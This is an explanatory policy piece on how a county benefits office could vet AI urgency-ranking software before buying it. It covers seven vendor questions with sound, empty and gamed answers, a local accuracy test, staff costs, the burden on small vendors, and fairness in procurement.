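Governments that want a complete purchasing process can use IEEE 3119, a 177-page standard that the engineering association IEEE (2025) published in May and sells for $172. According to Kim and Kesari, it covers defining the problem, requesting bids, evaluating vendors and monitoring the contract. A purchasing department could use it to decide where a short protocol fits, but few officials are likely to use a document that long in a meeting with a vendor.

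### Seven questions about a benefits tool

This protocol is an untested illustration. A county benefits office receives 1,000 applications a month. About 100 are urgent, because the applicants may soon lose their homes or run out of food. Staff can handle 200 applications quickly, and the others wait three weeks. A vendor offers software that ranks applications by urgency, so that staff can start with the top 200. The software misses any urgent application that it ranks below the top 200.

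Michigan's unemployment agency, using software, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. According to Kim and Kesari, the software contract had no meaningful provision for independent audits of the system's performance.

The notes in brackets show what each gamed answer hides:

| Question | Sound answer | Empty answer | Gamed answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
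| 1. What does the software predict, and who decided the right answers it learned from? | "Whether two caseworkers who read the whole file called it urgent" | "It uses advanced AI to identify need" | "Urgency" (it learned which applications staff had handled fastest, often because the applicant kept phoning) | "Show us ten training cases and explain how each got its label" |
| 2. Where and when did you collect the data, and how do those applicants differ from ours? | "Two counties, 2023 to 2025, with few rural applicants" | "A large and diverse dataset" | "Data from 30 states" (nearly all of it from one city) | "How many cases came from each place and year?" |
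| 3. If we can handle only the top fifth quickly, how many of 100 urgent applications will it miss? | "6, and it puts 12 of every 100 routine ones in the top fifth. Here is the test report" | "It is highly accurate" | "Only 2" (if staff handle the top half) | "How many applications did you count as top-ranked in that test?" |
| 4. How many does it miss in each group of applicants, and which groups haven't you tested? | "5 of 100 in English and 14 of 100 in Spanish. We haven't tested by disability" | "We take fairness very seriously" | "It is equally accurate for every group" (it misses more urgent cases in Spanish but raises fewer false alarms) | "For each group, give us the two kinds of error separately" |
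| 5. Who outside your company has tested it, who paid, and can we contact them? | "A state university. We paid, and here are the report and the researcher's number" | "Results are available on request" | "Yes, a fully independent laboratory" (the vendor removed the bad results) | Ask the tester for the full report and whether the vendor could change it |
| 6. Which agencies have used it, including any that stopped? | A complete list, with one that cancelled and its reason | "Dozens of satisfied customers" | Three names (all of them get a discount for acting as references) | Choose two from the complete list at random and ask what it missed last month |
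| 7. Can we test it on our own past applications before we sign? | "Yes, and you should keep the right answers from us" | "We'd love to give you a demonstration" | "Yes, send us the files and decisions first so that we can configure it" (it will adjust the software to fit them) | "Will you run it on different files, with the answers withheld, while we watch?" |

The follow-ups to the first four questions are mostly requests for counts or examples, which a county official can compare without knowing how the software works. The last three questions bring in people or data the vendor doesn't control, so the answers don't all depend on the vendor's own test report.

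Only question 2 closely resembles a type of question for which there is even moderate evidence that the answers predict performance, and that evidence comes from medical models. The county should therefore use the answers to the other questions mainly to decide what to check, and give the local test the most weight.

The county should also decide in advance which answers will end the purchase. It could reasonably end it if the vendor refuses to give a number for question 3 or to allow a local test. A missing outside study shouldn't end the purchase, because the county can run its own test.

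#### Running the local test

To answer question 7, the office could take 100 past applications that staff recorded as urgent. Two caseworkers would reread them to confirm that they were urgent, and replace any that weren't. The office would then mix the 100 with 900 past applications recorded as routine, have the software rank all 1,000, and count how many of the 100 fell outside the top 200.

Some of the 900 applications may have been urgent without anyone noticing, and the test would wrongly penalize the software for ranking them highly. To check for this, caseworkers could reread the routine applications that the software put near the top, without knowing why those were selected.

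The limit of ten misses may also be too strict or too lenient. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement recommends comparing an AI tool with a person doing the same task. If caseworkers who skim new applications miss 20 of 100 urgent ones, software that misses 12 would help applicants even though it fails the test. If they miss only three, software that misses nine would pass even though it does worse than the caseworkers. The office should first measure how many urgent applications its own caseworkers miss, then set the limit accordingly.

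Good results on old applications may not last, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. If the software passes, the office should run it on new applications for a few months while staff still read every file, and compare the two rankings before relying on it.

### What the protocol costs

Staff time is the main cost to the county. With five vendors, a rough estimate might be:

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
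| Two officials read each vendor's answers | 15 |
| Two officials meet each vendor for an hour | 10 |
| Staff check two answers from each of two finalists | 8 |
| Two caseworkers reread 100 applications, at 15 minutes each | 50 |
| Staff run the test and count the errors | 10 |
| **Total** | **93** |

At $60 an hour, this comes to about $5,600. The median state AI contract in the dataset Kim and Kesari used was worth about $1 million, so the protocol would add around 0.6 percent to the cost. For a $10,000 subscription, the full protocol would cost too much, so an official might ask only questions 3 and 6 and spend an afternoon trying the product.

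San José runs its reviews without a dedicated budget by using existing staff, but a small county may have no staff time to spare. Neighbouring counties could share the work of writing questions and checking references, but each would still need to test the software on its own applications.

#### The burden on small vendors

A vendor can reuse most of its answers to the first six questions, but it has to take part in a new local test for every buyer. If each test takes 40 hours of a vendor's time and five vendors compete, they will spend 200 hours in total, and the four that lose will earn nothing from it. This is harder for a company of three people than for a large one. The county can limit the burden by testing only two finalists and paying both for their time.

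The threat of damages can also drive away honest vendors. A small company may fear that a careless mistake on a form will cost it $80,000. The county could let vendors correct any answer without penalty until it announces which answers it will check. Honest vendors could then fix their mistakes, and vendors that lied would have to choose between correcting their answers and risking damages.

#### Secrecy and equal treatment

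Bidders can reasonably expect to know how the county will judge them, but a test loses much of its value if they see it in advance. The best compromise is to publish the questions and pass marks but keep the test cases secret. The Open Contracting Partnership advises agencies to set criteria with explicit weights before reading proposals. In Washington, DC, for example, the handbook gives technical merit up to 75 points and price up to 25.

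A random draw is fair only if every bidder faces the same one. If one vendor has to produce its log for a quiet month and another vendor has to produce its log for a month with a major failure, luck could decide the contract. The county should make one draw for all bidders after bidding closes and keep a record of how it made the draw.

Follow-up questions are harder to standardise, because a vague answer needs more of them than a clear one. A losing vendor could complain that officials helped its rival improve a poor answer. Publishing the follow-ups in advance, giving each vendor equal time and keeping notes would reduce this risk. The rules differ between governments, so a procurement lawyer should check the plan before the county invites bids.

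The current supplier can also have an unfair advantage, since it may already hold the past applications that the county wants to use in the test. The county could choose applications that the supplier never handled. Applications contain sensitive personal information, so staff should remove names and addresses or have vendors run their software on the county's own computers. Vendors may remember the applications or keep copies, so the county will need to choose different applications for its next purchase.
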